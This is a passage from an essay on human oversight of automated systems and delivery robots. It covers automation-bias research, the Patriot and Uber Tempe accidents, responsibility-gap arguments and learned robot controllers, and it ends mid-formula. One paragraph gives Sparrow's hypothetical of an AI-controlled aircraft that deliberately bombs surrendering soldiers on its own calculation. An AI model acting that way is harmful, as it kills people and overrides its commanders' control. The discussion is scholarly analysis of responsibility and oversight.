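| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, but not quite statistically significant |

The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The effect was much stronger in studies comparing automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also chose or carried out actions. In those studies, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure. This suggests that people recover better if they have been choosing the actions themselves.

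The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Six studies crossed the boundary, but judging by the individual values, only two can have contributed to that figure, and the same research group in Berlin ran both. The method also recorded only whether differences were statistically significant, so tau does not measure how many seconds or errors the automation added.

One of the 18 studies involved a robot. Li, Wickens and colleagues had participants control a simulated robotic arm with different stages of automation. Of the studies in the meta-analysis, this one showed the greatest benefit in routine operation, the largest fall in workload and the greatest loss of situation awareness. An operator may therefore find a robot easiest to use when they know least about what it is doing.

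*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear control-room experiment. It tested operators with a computerised procedure system at three degrees of automation and without the system. More automation improved the operators' measured awareness and did not make them worse at handling failures. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

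Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defended the meta-analysis in a reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation). Their main objection is that the failure was in the plant, not the automation. A valve did not close, but the procedure system kept working, so a more capable assistant might naturally have helped. They also object that the awareness test asked operators which measurements were important rather than what the values were, and that eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

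The objection about the valve seems right, and it separates two situations a robot's supervisor may face. If a pallet blocks the pavement and the robot describes it correctly, more automation may help the supervisor deal with it. If the robot mistakes a cyclist for a shadow, the supervisor has to notice the error, which is closer to what the lumberjack model describes. Wickens and colleagues themselves treat the effect's strength in real workplaces as an open question.

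### Agreeing with the machine

People can also fail by accepting a wrong answer while the automation is running normally. Bode describes automation bias as trusting a system's output more than one's own judgement, and notes that it increases under pressure and stress. It can lead to an error of commission, such as approving a dangerous crossing because the robot recommended it, or an error of omission, such as missing a cyclist because no alarm sounded.

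Automation bias can occur even when the machine only advises. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids with different degrees of automation, and a manual condition, in a supervisory control task. Complacency and automation bias appeared regardless of the degree of automation, but participants had trouble returning to manual work only with the most automated aid.

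Under an approval rule, silence no longer counts as consent, but a person who approves out of habit adds little judgement, which weakens the case for relying on approval alone. A company could test its supervisors by occasionally sending them a request they should refuse. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting it. Such tests should therefore probably be rare and be run on a simulator.

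### Taking over a moving car

Driving research most directly measures how long people need to take back control. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in which people had to take control back from a car. On average, they took a little under three seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when the request included a sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. They were slower when they had been holding a device or doing something that required looking away from the road. Where the average was longer, individual times also varied more, so the slowest drivers could take far longer than the average.

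In three seconds, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 42 metres, and the delivery robot at 3 metres a second covers 9. The response times measure when people start to respond, which may be well before they understand the situation. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing whether there is a motorcycle alongside. Volunteers in an experiment may also be more prepared to intervene than someone who has ridden for a year without needing to.

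A more recent meta-analysis covers partial automation (SAE level 2), in which the driver must still watch the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings in the literature. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found a workload similar to that of manual driving. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road far more often. These mixed results are a reason not to assume that every driver stops paying attention once the automation is on, but they don't show that drivers can be relied on to keep watching.

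Other recent work relies mainly on the older experiments. For example, Johnson (2025), writing about worker-centred industry, treats the lumberjack trade-off as established and recommends intermediate or adaptable automation to reduce it. This shows that the older results still influence designers, but it does not independently confirm them.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft. They shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing its pilot.

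According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 findings on the Tornado, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar. The crew's equipment sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

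People had made several important decisions long before that minute began. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles using criteria based on the many types that existed worldwide, which the inquiry considered too broad for the threat in Iraq. The returning Tornado matched those criteria, and its identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't get a fuller picture of the airspace from other units.

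Training had also taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It focused on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew had the authority to hold fire and a working way to do it. They also had a minute, 15 times as long as the supervisor had in the cyclist example. But almost all their information came from the system that had made the mistake, and they had no practice in doubting it. A reliable link to another unit might have helped them more than another minute looking at the same screen.

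A Defense Science Board task force found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. With about 41,000 flights and 60 Patriot deployments, there were millions of possible encounters, so even a very rare error was likely to occur at least once. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it.

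### Supervision that works

People in the loop sometimes prevent disasters. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly indicated that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He later said that he hadn't been certain, but that he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He had minutes to think, knew the system well and had a second source to compare it with.

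Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that was gradually losing power from one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated so well that the pilot did not notice the problem. When the autopilot could no longer cope, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet, but the crew still had enough skill and height to recover it.

A delivery robot's wheel loop could hide a fault in the same way. If a brake began to stick, the controller would keep adding power to maintain the speed, and the supervisor would see a robot moving normally. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems also monitor for unusual trends and fail obviously. The robot could, for example, warn the supervisor whenever the motor needs much more power than the slope should require.

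It is hard to know how often supervision prevents harm, because a crash leads to an investigation, while a supervisor who stops a robot two metres from a cyclist may leave only one line in a log. Accident reports alone therefore make supervisors look less useful than they are. Experiments record successes as well as failures, and several have tested ways to keep people involved.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared manual, partly automated and fully automated control for pilots. In the partly automated version, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this version than under full automation. This fits the boundary in the meta-analysis, because the machine handled the information and the person still selected the action.

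Sharing every task between a person and a computer isn't necessarily better. Kaber and Endsley tested ten ways of dividing work between student and computer. Thirty university students had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. There were too many boxes to remove them all, so the students needed a strategy. To test awareness, the experimenters froze the simulation at random moments and asked the students what was happening.

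The students dealt with more boxes when the computer helped carry out their choices than when they did everything by hand, which was also when they let the most boxes get past them. They dealt with fewer when they generated strategies with the computer than when they did so alone. Students removing boxes are quite different from people supervising robots, but the results suggest giving the person a distinct decision to make instead of joint responsibility for everything.

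Another approach is to make the automation show what it is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped operators when the automation controlled individual components, but their third experiment did not reproduce the benefit when the automation carried out whole procedures. A display that explains why a robot has stopped may therefore be useful, but it is too early to assume that a similar display will let a supervisor follow the robot's entire journey.

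To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggests letting them control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or using a simulator if that is impractical. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training because they rarely intervene. A delivery company may therefore need to spend more on training as its robots improve and need less help.

Accepting some loss of awareness can also be reasonable. Suppose one robot makes a dangerous error at 10 of every 10,000 crossings, and an alert supervisor catches 90 per cent of them, so one gets through. A better robot makes only one error in 10,000 crossings. Its bored supervisor catches just 30 per cent of errors, but an average of only 0.7 get through, so cyclists are safer. These numbers are invented, and a company would need real ones before making this argument, but the example shows why poor takeover performance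 doesn't by itself prove that a system is too automated.

### How much time each position needs

As a starting point, Bainbridge relates what an operator can do to the time available. Operators can shut a process down manually if it can safely keep running for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. For failures between these extremes, operators can sometimes gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them.

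Together with the takeover times and failures described above, this gives a rough guide to when a person has real control. The "time available" runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when action can still prevent the harm.

| Time available | Position the evidence supports | Example from the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about 3 seconds | Out of the loop, with an automatic response | Braking for a cyclist |
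| About 3 to 10 seconds | On the loop as an extra safeguard, if the person is already watching and well practised | Stopping a robot that is heading for the kerb |
| About 10 seconds to a few minutes | In the loop, with the robot stopped and a source of information besides its own conclusion | Approving a road crossing |
| Several minutes or more | In the loop, including diagnosis and manual control | Working out why a robot is stuck |

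The top and bottom rows have the strongest support. The exact boundaries between rows are a judgement, because the driving studies measured people sitting in the car, while a remote supervisor also faces message delays and possibly a queue of other robots. The Patriot crew had a minute, which puts them in the third row. Their case shows that time is not enough without independent information and training in false alarms.

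The third row also depends on the robot being able to wait safely. A delivery robot can usually do so at a kerb, but not in the middle of a road, so the supervisor must decide before it starts to cross. While crossing, the robot must handle any sudden danger without help. Bainbridge advises against building a plant that needs a reliable automatic response but can't have one, if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. Similarly, if a delivery robot can't reliably handle sudden danger on a road, that road should be outside its operating limits.

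## What is lost when a robot is treated as a black box in deciding who is responsible?

Suppose the company sends its delivery robot across such a road anyway, and a cyclist gets hurt. Somebody at the company approved the route. Saying that the robot decided to cross leaves out that approval, and may make it seem that nobody was responsible. Two philosophers have argued that for some machines this conclusion would be correct, because no person could fairly answer for what the machine did.

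### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a supposed situation in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Matthias (2004) introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap*, an article about machines that learn.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
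2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do. If the machine does it, the operator answers for the result, and if it does something else, the manufacturer does.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Nobody, therefore, has enough control over some of its actions.
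5. It would be unfair to hold anybody responsible for those actions.

One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns from the traffic in its building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. Another is a robot pet that learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and then runs into a child. Matthias doesn't want to ban such machines. He thinks people need them for tasks too complicated for fixed programs, so morality and law will have to find another way to deal with the harm.

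In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, deliberately rather than through a targeting error. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks who could be put on trial for the bombing.

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
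2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that this might happen, or if the machine learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible if the machine really chose its own target.
4. The machine is not responsible either. Holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and it cannot suffer in a way that would matter to us morally.
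5. Using such weapons is therefore unethical.

Sparrow applies this to future weapons with something like beliefs and values of their own. He considers existing weapons closer to long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Future weapons would be more like child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but don't understand enough to take the blame.

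### Where "the robot decided" ends the inquiry

Matthias's case of a Mars vehicle that drives into a hole shows most clearly how the word "decision" can replace an explanation. A technician on Earth can drive the vehicle remotely, but it also steers round obstacles by itself. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the ground and an estimate of how difficult the crossing was. When the camera later produces a similar picture, the software uses the stored estimate to determine whether the vehicle should go round.

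Matthias clears the technician because the cause was "a decision taken by the machine's control software itself". He clears the programmer because the method was reasonable, the code was correct, and the vehicle had collected some of the data after it landed. He ends the inquiry there, without explaining how the software produced the decision.

The vehicle might have failed to go round the hole because the picture of it resembled earlier pictures of flat ground, so the software gave it a difficulty score below the limit for going round. Each part of this explanation leads back to somebody's choice. An engineer decided to judge the ground from pictures, without a sensor that measures depth. Someone set how similar two pictures had to be, and what the vehicle should do when nothing in its memory was similar enough. Someone also decided how much to test it on holes and shadows. Perhaps all of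 them chose well, since an extra sensor adds weight and a mission to Mars can't carry everything, but nobody can tell without asking them.

In the other examples, too, designers could have limited what the machine did. The lift's designers could have added a rule that no call waits longer than five minutes, whatever the software has learned, and the toy's designers could have capped its speed. Matthias also describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer whose makers preferred false alarms to missed cancers, and he credits them for this. He is right, but if people deserve credit for where they set a threshold, they can also deserve blame for it.

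Much of Matthias's article explains how different kinds of learning software work, and he argues that nobody can directly read what a trained network has stored. His argument is weak where it infers a lack of control from a lack of predictability. An engineer who can't predict a particular error may still have a good deal of control over how often errors happen and how much damage they do. Matthias says in a footnote that error statistics don't help with responsibility because they are no guarantee against errors. But they would often help an accident investigator, because an engineer who knew that one crossing in a thousand went wrong had a reason to keep the robot off that road.

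Sparrow's argument depends on defining an autonomous agent as one whose actions originate in the agent and reflect its own ends. He holds that nobody else can be responsible for such actions, so once a machine meets this definition, it takes little further argument to clear the programmer and the officer of responsibility. A delivery robot called "autonomous" because it runs without an operator doesn't meet the definition, and applying Sparrow's conclusion to it changes the meaning of "autonomous" partway through the argument.

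### How a metaphor closes the box

The technology ethicists Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman think this change of meaning misleads much of the debate about military robots. In *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare* (2014), they accept that it can seem at first as if humans should not be held responsible for what an autonomous robot does, and they trace this impression to a metaphor. Autonomy in people is associated with free will, intention and responsibility, so calling a robot autonomous encourages people to think of it as someone who makes their own decisions.

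The metaphor also seems to explain the robot's behaviour. Few people ask what mechanism led a colleague to choose to go home early, and they may not ask what led a robot to "choose" to leave the kerb, although its makers could describe a good part of the mechanism. Autonomy then becomes a black box because nobody has looked inside. Johnson and Noorman propose examining what engineers mean by autonomy and how they build it, and argue that doing so considerably changes the questions about responsibility.

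*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017), a reprint of a 2014 article, describes three engineering meanings of autonomy. The Defense Science Board provided another in its 2012 report, which urged designers to think of autonomy as collaboration between people and machines rather than as a property of the vehicle alone. Each meaning raises different questions about the delivery robot and the cyclist.

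| What "autonomous" means | In the delivery robot | What to ask after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | It carries out a long series of programmed steps | Who wrote the step that took it off the kerb, and who tested it? |
| Able to navigate with an internal model | It plans its route on a stored map of pavements and kerbs | Who supplied the map, and what happens when the map is wrong? |
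| Responsive to its surroundings | It stops when the laser scanner detects something close | Who chose the stopping distance, and what can the scanner miss? |
| Part of a team with people | A supervisor approves the manoeuvre from a video picture | What could the supervisor see, and for how long? |

All of these questions involve people, and a company's records could probably answer most of them. None of them is about whether the robot has free will.

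Johnson and Noorman's main example is a military drone that its makers call autonomous because it can take off from and land on an aircraft carrier. A newspaper reader could easily confuse this with choosing whom to attack, which is a very different ability. Even for take-off and landing, "autonomous" may apply only in normal conditions. In abnormal ones an operator has to step in, so somebody has to make sure the operator can follow what the aircraft is doing. People who simply call the drone autonomous may overlook both the operator and the person who designed the operator's screen.

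Johnson and Noorman also reject the idea that complex technology will inevitably produce a responsibility gap. In the Technology and Society article, they argue that if such a gap appears, it will be because people chose to use machines without knowing how they would behave and without rules about who is responsible for them. They accept that nobody may be able to predict a machine's every action, but somebody will still have judged it reliable enough for the job, and that judgement can be careful or careless.

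This is a good reply to the claim that *nobody* is responsible for *anything*, but a less complete reply to Matthias. He says that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but calls that a separate matter from the missed meeting. Whether it is separate depends on why people are asking who is responsible. A court awarding compensation may need to find only that a careless decision led to the harm. Someone deciding how severely to blame an engineer will also consider how much of the particular accident the engineer could have expected.

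### Responsibility practices

Johnson and Noorman recommend looking at *responsibility practices* instead of searching for the one person whose action caused the harm. In an article first printed in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2014), they define these practices as the established ways in which people in a community understand, evaluate and distribute responsibility. People acquire responsibilities because others expect certain behaviour of them in a given setting, and because they know the consequences of falling short. A new engineer, for instance, learns part of the job's duties from managers and colleagues.

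Treating a robot as a black box can hide people's responsibilities, many of which arise before any accident. Johnson and Noorman describe a hospital robot that finds its own way to patients so that doctors can treat them by video. Its developers have to make it safe and test it, the hospital has to train the staff, and the staff have to use it as intended. Whoever bought the robot should have checked that it wouldn't disrupt the hospital's other procedures. Someone who saw only the robot bump into a patient would probably not consider the buyer's responsibility.

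Noorman applies the idea to American military drones in *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013). She argues that the people involved continually negotiate what the technology should do and what responsibility means, and that this negotiation determines how far people are responsible for a robot's behaviour. Supervisors at a delivery company negotiate in this sense when they refuse to take responsibility for a robot's road crossings unless they get a second camera view.

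For the accident at the kerb, such an approach would look for at least the following.

| What the closed box hides | The question to ask |
|---|---|
| Task allocation | Was leaving the kerb the robot's choice or the supervisor's? |
| Operating limits | Had the company approved this road, at this hour and in this weather? |
| Thresholds | How sure did the software have to be that the road was clear? |
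| Known faults | Had the robots misread cyclists before, and who saw the reports? |
| Testing | Had anyone tried this manoeuvre with a cyclist nearby? |
| Staffing | How many other robots was the supervisor looking after? |
| Foresight | Who knew enough of all this to expect an accident? |

Foresight is the hardest fact to establish because it depends on who knew several of the other facts at once. The engineer who set the threshold may have assumed that the supervisor watches one robot at a time, and the manager who assigned 21 robots to each supervisor may never have heard of the threshold.

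### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a driverless car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to monitor the car and take over if necessary, was in the driver's seat.

Viewed from the outside, the car's inputs were a dark road and a woman crossing it where drivers wouldn't expect her. Its output was to hit her at 39 miles an hour after hardly slowing down. An observer could conclude that the sensors had missed her, or that nothing could have detected her in time. Tempe's police chief came close to the second conclusion the day after the crash. After watching the car's video, she told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been hard to avoid whether a person or a computer had been driving.

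The US National Transportation Safety Board had access to the car's data and to Uber's staff and records when it investigated the crash. According to its 2019 report, the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Detected her by laser scanner and classified her as "other", not moving |
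| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Changed the classification again and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer round, and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Ended the wait, began to slow the car gently and sounded an alarm |

The woman crossing the road was over 100 metres away when the car first detected her, about four times the distance it needed for a hard stop. The problem was how the software used its detections. It predicted an object's path from its past positions, but stopped using those positions each time it reclassified the object. A woman walking steadily across the road could therefore repeatedly be treated as stationary. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away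 from a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second wait deliberately because the software produced false alarms, and braking hard for nothing can cause an accident. During the wait, the software checked the hazard and the person in the driver's seat had a chance to act. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound the alarm and slow gradually.

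A rough calculation gives the cost of that second. When the wait began, the car was travelling at about 19.2 metres a second and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Had it immediately slowed by 7 metres per second every second, a hard stop on a dry road, its speed on reaching her would have been

*√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 7.8 metres a second*

That is about 17 miles an hour. The true speed would have been somewhat higher because brakes take a moment to build up force, but she would also have had a little longer to get clear.

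The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brake, which Uber's system switched off whenever the computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that brake working. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The investigators also examined the operator's conduct and Uber's supervision. Vasquez had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards the centre of the car, where her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had put two employees in each test car until autumn 2017, when it cut the number to one. It filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings. Its self-driving division had no safety manager and no formal safety plan.

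The technology news site The Information later reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck programme, had emailed a warning to executives and lawyers five days before the crash. He wrote that the test cars were having too many accidents and that the company didn't vet or train its backup drivers properly.

The Safety Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

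The Tempe case therefore supports most of what Johnson and Noorman claim. Examining the system replaced the question of whether the car could have seen her with questions about who added the wait, who switched off Volvo's brake and who removed the second employee. But the case is easy in one respect, because the car's software was not rewriting itself on the road and investigators could reconstruct its output to a tenth of a second. Investigators may answer the same questions less well when a controller is harder to reconstruct.

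### Who answered for the death

Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. The following year, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Her lawyers maintained that she had been listening to the programme, not watching it, and had been looking at a work device. In July 2023 Vasquez, the only person convicted over the crash, pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

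The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of someone like Vasquez a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and this protects the system and its makers. Elish developed the idea partly from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, for which the operators and pilots received much of the public blame.

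Elish's term fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez could have braked at any time, and watching the road was her main duty. Police investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash, so she was not a scapegoat with no control. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, as Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down. Its software also relied on her during the wait and sounded no alarm until the wait was over. Elish's idea does apply to how blame was distributed, since only Vasquez was convicted, which can seem odd even if she deserved it.

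The outcome also suggests that opening the box isn't enough. The Safety Board had published its findings about Uber before prosecutors charged Vasquez, but those findings didn't lead to a charge against the company or any of its managers. Knowing how a death happened makes it possible to assign responsibility more fairly, but someone still has to do it.

### What if everyone was only slightly at fault?

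An investigation may find a dozen contributors, none of whom seems to have done enough wrong to be held responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, and it is older than robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that the more complex the system, the harder it is to ascribe responsibility when something goes wrong. A sceptic could say that Johnson and Noorman have replaced the machine with an organisation but still left nobody answerable.

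In Tempe, each contributor had some excuse, and each relied on another part of the system to catch the error. The engineers could say that the wait prevented needless braking and that a person was there to take over. The managers who removed the second employee could say that the first was still in the car. Vasquez could say that the car had driven the route many times without trouble.

One reply is that Uber should have assigned someone to check whether these assumptions fit together, and it had assigned nobody. The people who ran the division failed in this, even if each engineer's work looked reasonable on its own. This reply seems right for Tempe, but it would be less persuasive for a company that had a competent safety manager, followed its plan and had an accident anyway.

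The philosopher Sven Nyholm treats the problem as one of collaboration between people and machines. He accepts that an automated car has limited agency, since it pursues goals and follows rules, but he denies that it acts alone. People set its goals, supervise it and can stop it, so he compares it to someone acting under another person's authority. A robot can do most of the task without taking on any of the responsibility. Nyholm prefers to ask which of the people involved is *most* responsible, rather than whether anyone is, and he suggests several tests for deciding this.

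| Nyholm's test | Applied to Tempe |
|---|---|
| Who supervises the robot? | Vasquez on the road, and Uber's managers over the longer term |
| Who can start, take over or stop it? | Vasquez during the drive, while Uber could stop the whole programme |
| Whose preferences does it follow? | Uber's, including its preference for fewer false alarms |
| Who is best placed to watch how it behaves? | Vasquez for one journey, Uber for patterns across the fleet |
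| Who understands in general terms how it works? | Uber's engineers, far better than Vasquez |

The answers in the right-hand column come from applying Nyholm's tests and are not his own. Most of them point to Uber, but those about the last few seconds point to Vasquez. Nyholm offers no formula for weighing them. Two reasonable people could therefore use his tests and disagree about who was more responsible, though their disagreement would at least be about people and checkable facts.

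His approach also doesn't help much with a machine that nobody supervises or updates. If a company goes bankrupt and one of its robots keeps running, the robot may have no current collaborator. The responsible person would then have to be whoever left it running, which means judging a past decision.

Accounts of collective responsibility offer another answer to the problem of many hands. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their 2011 book on group agency, argue that an organisation can be responsible in its own right. It must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. One of their examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, capsized and killed 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the company's prosecution for manslaughter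 failed because English law at the time required a senior individual to be personally guilty.

Uber seems to meet List and Pettit's conditions. It chose to test on public roads with one person per car, it had the recordings and the warning, and it could have put the second employee back. The Safety Board's phrase "inadequate safety culture" also describes an organisation more than any single member. List and Pettit don't think group responsibility excuses the members, so someone who blames Uber can also blame Vasquez or a particular manager.

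Sparrow refused to hold a machine responsible because it can't suffer. A company can't suffer either, but unlike a machine, it is made up of people who can understand a criticism and act on it. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second wait, left Volvo's emergency brake switched on during automated driving and went back to two employees per car. But a company can also disappear or change hands. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora in 2020, while the case against Vasquez was still going on.

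Blame is only one of the things people want after a death. Even if no one deserved much blame for Herzberg's death, her family could reasonably expect an explanation, the public could expect an account of how the state had permitted the tests, and engineers elsewhere would have a duty to look for the same fault in their own cars.

### Does describing a practice settle who ought to answer?

Another objection to responsibility practices is that they may be unfair. If an industry always blames the operator, doing so is an established practice even if it is unjust. Noorman's thesis covers both whether people *are* responsible and whether others will *consider* them responsible, but negotiation may not settle both questions in the same way. A company with good lawyers may negotiate its way out of being considered responsible even though it is.

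Johnson and Noorman have a partial answer, because they make recommendations as well as describe. Their recommendations start from the principle that human beings are responsible for the behaviour of artificial agents, which rules out blaming the robot but doesn't determine which human should answer. They also want developers to address responsibility while a design can still change. By the time a robot is on the street, earlier decisions may have made some assignments of responsibility impossible. If the delivery robot can't show a supervisor the road behind it, for example, no contract can sensibly make the supervisor answer for cyclists who come from there.

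In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest agreeing in advance who is responsible. They share Sparrow's view that somebody must be responsible for everything done in a war, but they think he overlooked "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for an autonomous robot's actions before it goes into use. A director of the delivery company could do the same for its robots.

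This arrangement would give the injured cyclist someone to hold to account, and a director who expected to answer personally might take more interest in the tests. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't give the director knowledge of the robot or control over it. If she knew nothing about its faults and could do nothing about them, punishing her would be like punishing the commanding officer, which Sparrow worried was unfair, except that she had volunteered. The company could also pick a director it could spare. The arrangement is more convincing if the person who signs can also delay the launch.

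A fairer test would compare each assignment of responsibility with what the person could actually do. It can use the same conditions that real control over a robot requires: information, time, competence, authority and a working means of intervention. Vasquez had the authority to brake and a pedal that worked. She had several seconds to see Herzberg if she had been looking, but the software gave no warning until the end and her job made inattention likely. Uber's managers had no part in those seconds, but they had months to restore the second employee, the authority to do it, and recordings from which they could have learned why it was necessary.

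## Can the box be opened when the robot's controller is learned?

Investigators of the Tempe crash could point to a reclassification, a one-second wait and a disabled brake because Uber's engineers had built the car's software in separate parts. Delivery companies are starting to use learned controllers, which may have no such parts. Serve Robotics relied on hand-written navigation rules until late 2026, when it announced a model built with its fleet's delivery data. According to Boursorama's *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*, the company claimed a third fewer human interventions and speeds over 50 per cent higher in crowded places. If a robot with a learned controller leaves the kerb and a cyclist falls, its records may contain no entry as easy to interpret as "classified as a bicycle".

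### What may be unknown after an accident

The cyclist's lawyer may not know how the company designed and ran the robot, including who chose the training data. The company probably recorded most of this, and a court may be able to order the company to release those records.

The lawyer may also not know the sequence of events, such as when the cyclist came into view, what the robot commanded its wheels to do and whether the supervisor pressed stop. A recorder can store all of this if somebody fitted one beforehand.

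Even the engineers may not know why the network responded to those camera images with a command to leave the kerb. Only this gap in knowledge comes from the technology itself. Secrecy or poor record-keeping causes the others, and a company that calls its robot a black box may be failing to distinguish between them. Matthias's responsibility-gap argument depends on the unexplained output, but most of the findings about Tempe concerned Uber's choices and the order of events.

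The boundaries are a little blurred. For example, a company may keep all its training video, but nobody will have time to watch it all.

### From camera images to motor commands

A vision-language-action model is a neural network, or several closely connected ones, that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *UrbanVLA* (2025) describes one for delivery robots that matches a rough route to what the cameras show and plans a path. The model has completed real journeys of over 500 metres.

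Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, give a detailed account of a model that controls robot arms. It comes from the company Physical Intelligence and has about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It works roughly like this:

1. Up to four cameras each supply a current picture and up to six earlier ones. An image encoder turns them into tokens, lists of numbers that represent parts of the pictures.
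2. The instruction, such as "clean the kitchen", also becomes tokens. So does a more immediate goal, such as "open the fridge door", which comes from a person or a second learned model. Another model can add a generated picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards.
3. A network with four billion parameters, which started out as a general model of images and text, combines all these tokens.
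4. A smaller network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and turns them into 50 successive movement commands.
5. A conventional controller drives the motors to carry out these commands. Most of the robots take 50 commands a second, so one set covers a second. The robot uses the first 15 or 25 and then switches to a newly computed set.

The fourth step uses a method called flow matching. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, give the formula for two similar models. In training, a program mixes a demonstrated action *x₁* with a random number *x₀*:

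*x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁*

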